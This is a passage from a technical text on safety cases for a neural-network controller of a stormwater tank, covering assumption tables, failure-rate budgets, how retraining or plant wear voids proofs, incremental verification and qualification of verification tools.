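| The sensor error stays within its limit | Instrument engineer | Compare with a second sensor of another type | Use the more dangerous reading for each limit |
| The pump runs at the commanded rate | Maintenance manager | Compare with a flow meter | Start the spare pump |
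| The guard runs the verified program | Control engineer | Compare the program's digital fingerprint at each start | Keep the AI disconnected |
| No command can bypass the guard | Security manager | Inspect connections after every change | Return to manual control |

Suppose new houses and car parks send more rainwater to the tank, and over three years the highest inflow rises from 0.31 to 0.38 and then 0.44 m a minute. The third figure triggers a review, although the proof still holds. If the hydrologist raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.6, the guard's lower limit has to change from h − 8.5 to h − 8.4. The engineers can avoid a new proof if they initially prove the formula for every bound D between 0 and 1, using h − (9 − D) as the lower limit. The theorem then still applies when the hydrologist changes D within that range.

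The safety case also has to combine the proof with failure rates. Under the plant's old controller, the guard was allowed to fail on at most 0.2% of demands. If the sensor fails on 0.10% of demands, the pump on 0.05% and the guard's computer on 0.03%, the total is at most 0.18%, which meets the target if the proof has removed errors in the guard's logic. But if one demand in a thousand comes from a storm with more inflow than the proof covers, the total rises to 0.28% and the system misses the target. An assessor therefore has to count such storms even though the guard is proven.

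Many safety cases for AI rely instead on a comparison with the system it replaces. In their case study, Lee and colleagues examined an AI that replaces one of two people who score government tenders. Over 200 artificial cases, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, so they concluded that the AI was no worse. Such comparisons suit frequent, mild errors, but no trial of practical length can compare two controllers that each cause a flood once in thousands of years. A proof is much more useful for failures that rare.

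At most a tenth of the studies in the review linked the claims to monitoring during operation. Most existing safety cases therefore probably lack the items in the table's last two columns.

### When the network or the plant changes

Retraining a network voids any proof about its outputs, since the proof holds for only one set of weights. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without the system owner's knowledge. A utility that depends on proofs about a network should therefore refuse automatic updates.

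TR 5469 recommends planning for changes during development, for example by deciding what may trigger a new model and which checks must follow. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Planning a change in advance doesn't make a proof about the old weights valid for the new ones.

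Engineers can sometimes reuse much of the old verification work. The small tank network described earlier always outputs a pump rate of at least 0.6 when the level is between 8.5 and 9 m, and the requirement is 0.5. If engineers can prove that the retrained network's output differs from the old one by at most 0.08 over this range, its rate is at least 0.52 and the requirement still holds. This works for light retraining, but a network retrained from scratch may differ too much.

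Engineers can also reuse the way a verifier divided the problem. In the branch-and-bound example, the verifier had to show that the rule u = −0.5x reduces a deviation x between 0.5 and 1. It needed five checks, two of which only showed that a piece was too large. Suppose retraining changes the rule to u = −0.48x. Starting from the three pieces that worked before, the bounds on the next deviation are:

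- 0.74 on the piece from 0.75 to 1, where it must be below 0.75
- 0.525 on the piece from 0.625 to 0.75, where it must be below 0.625
- 0.4475 on the piece from 0.5 to 0.625, where it must be below 0.5

Three checks are now enough. If the new rule were −0.45x, the first bound would be 0.7625 and the verifier would have to split that piece again, but it could keep the other two.

Shubham Ugare and colleagues developed this idea in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). Their method also reorders the old splits to put the most useful ones first. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. However, the changes to the networks were small, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, and retraining a controller on a year of new operating data could change it more.

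For closed-loop proofs, a utility can try the old certificate on the new network. If the verifier confirms that the old Lyapunov function still decreases at every step, the utility doesn't need to train a new certificate.

Proofs about the guard still hold after retraining, but changes to the plant can void them even if nobody touches the software. Suppose a poorly maintained pump wears until it delivers only 90% of the commanded rate. At 9 m the guard commands a rate of 0.5, but the pump removes only 0.45 m, and with the greatest permitted inflow the level rises to 9.05 m. The guard's proof covers this case only after someone adds the wear to the model and raises the limits.

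### Qualified tools and qualified assessors

An assessor also has to decide whether to trust the software that produced a proof. IEC 61508 classifies tools by the harm they can do. An error in a compiler can put a fault into the guard, while an error in a verifier can only leave an existing fault undetected. The standard requires justification for both tools but is stricter about the compiler.

Neural network verifiers are hard to qualify because they change every year and still produce wrong results. A small program that checks finished proofs, such as a proof assistant's kernel, is easier to qualify, and if it checks the proofs, the large tool that searches for them needs no qualification. This is a strong practical reason to require verifiers to produce checkable proofs.

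TR 5469 notes that engineers may train a model with uncertified software and then convert it to run on a certified software engine. The conversion can change the rounding errors, so they have to verify the converted version or allow a margin for the difference.

Finally, somebody has to understand what the theorem means, and few safety assessors are likely to have experience with Lean or Rocq. IEC 61508 also uses the term "formal methods" so broadly that a supplier might claim to follow its recommendation to use them by drawing diagrams and generating code from those, without proving anything about the plant.

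An assessor can rely on the proof checker to verify the steps, but she needs the theorem in plain language, the list of assumptions and a way to test whether the specification detects errors. For example, she could ask the supplier to change the value in the guard from 8.5 to 8.9 and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to protect the tank.
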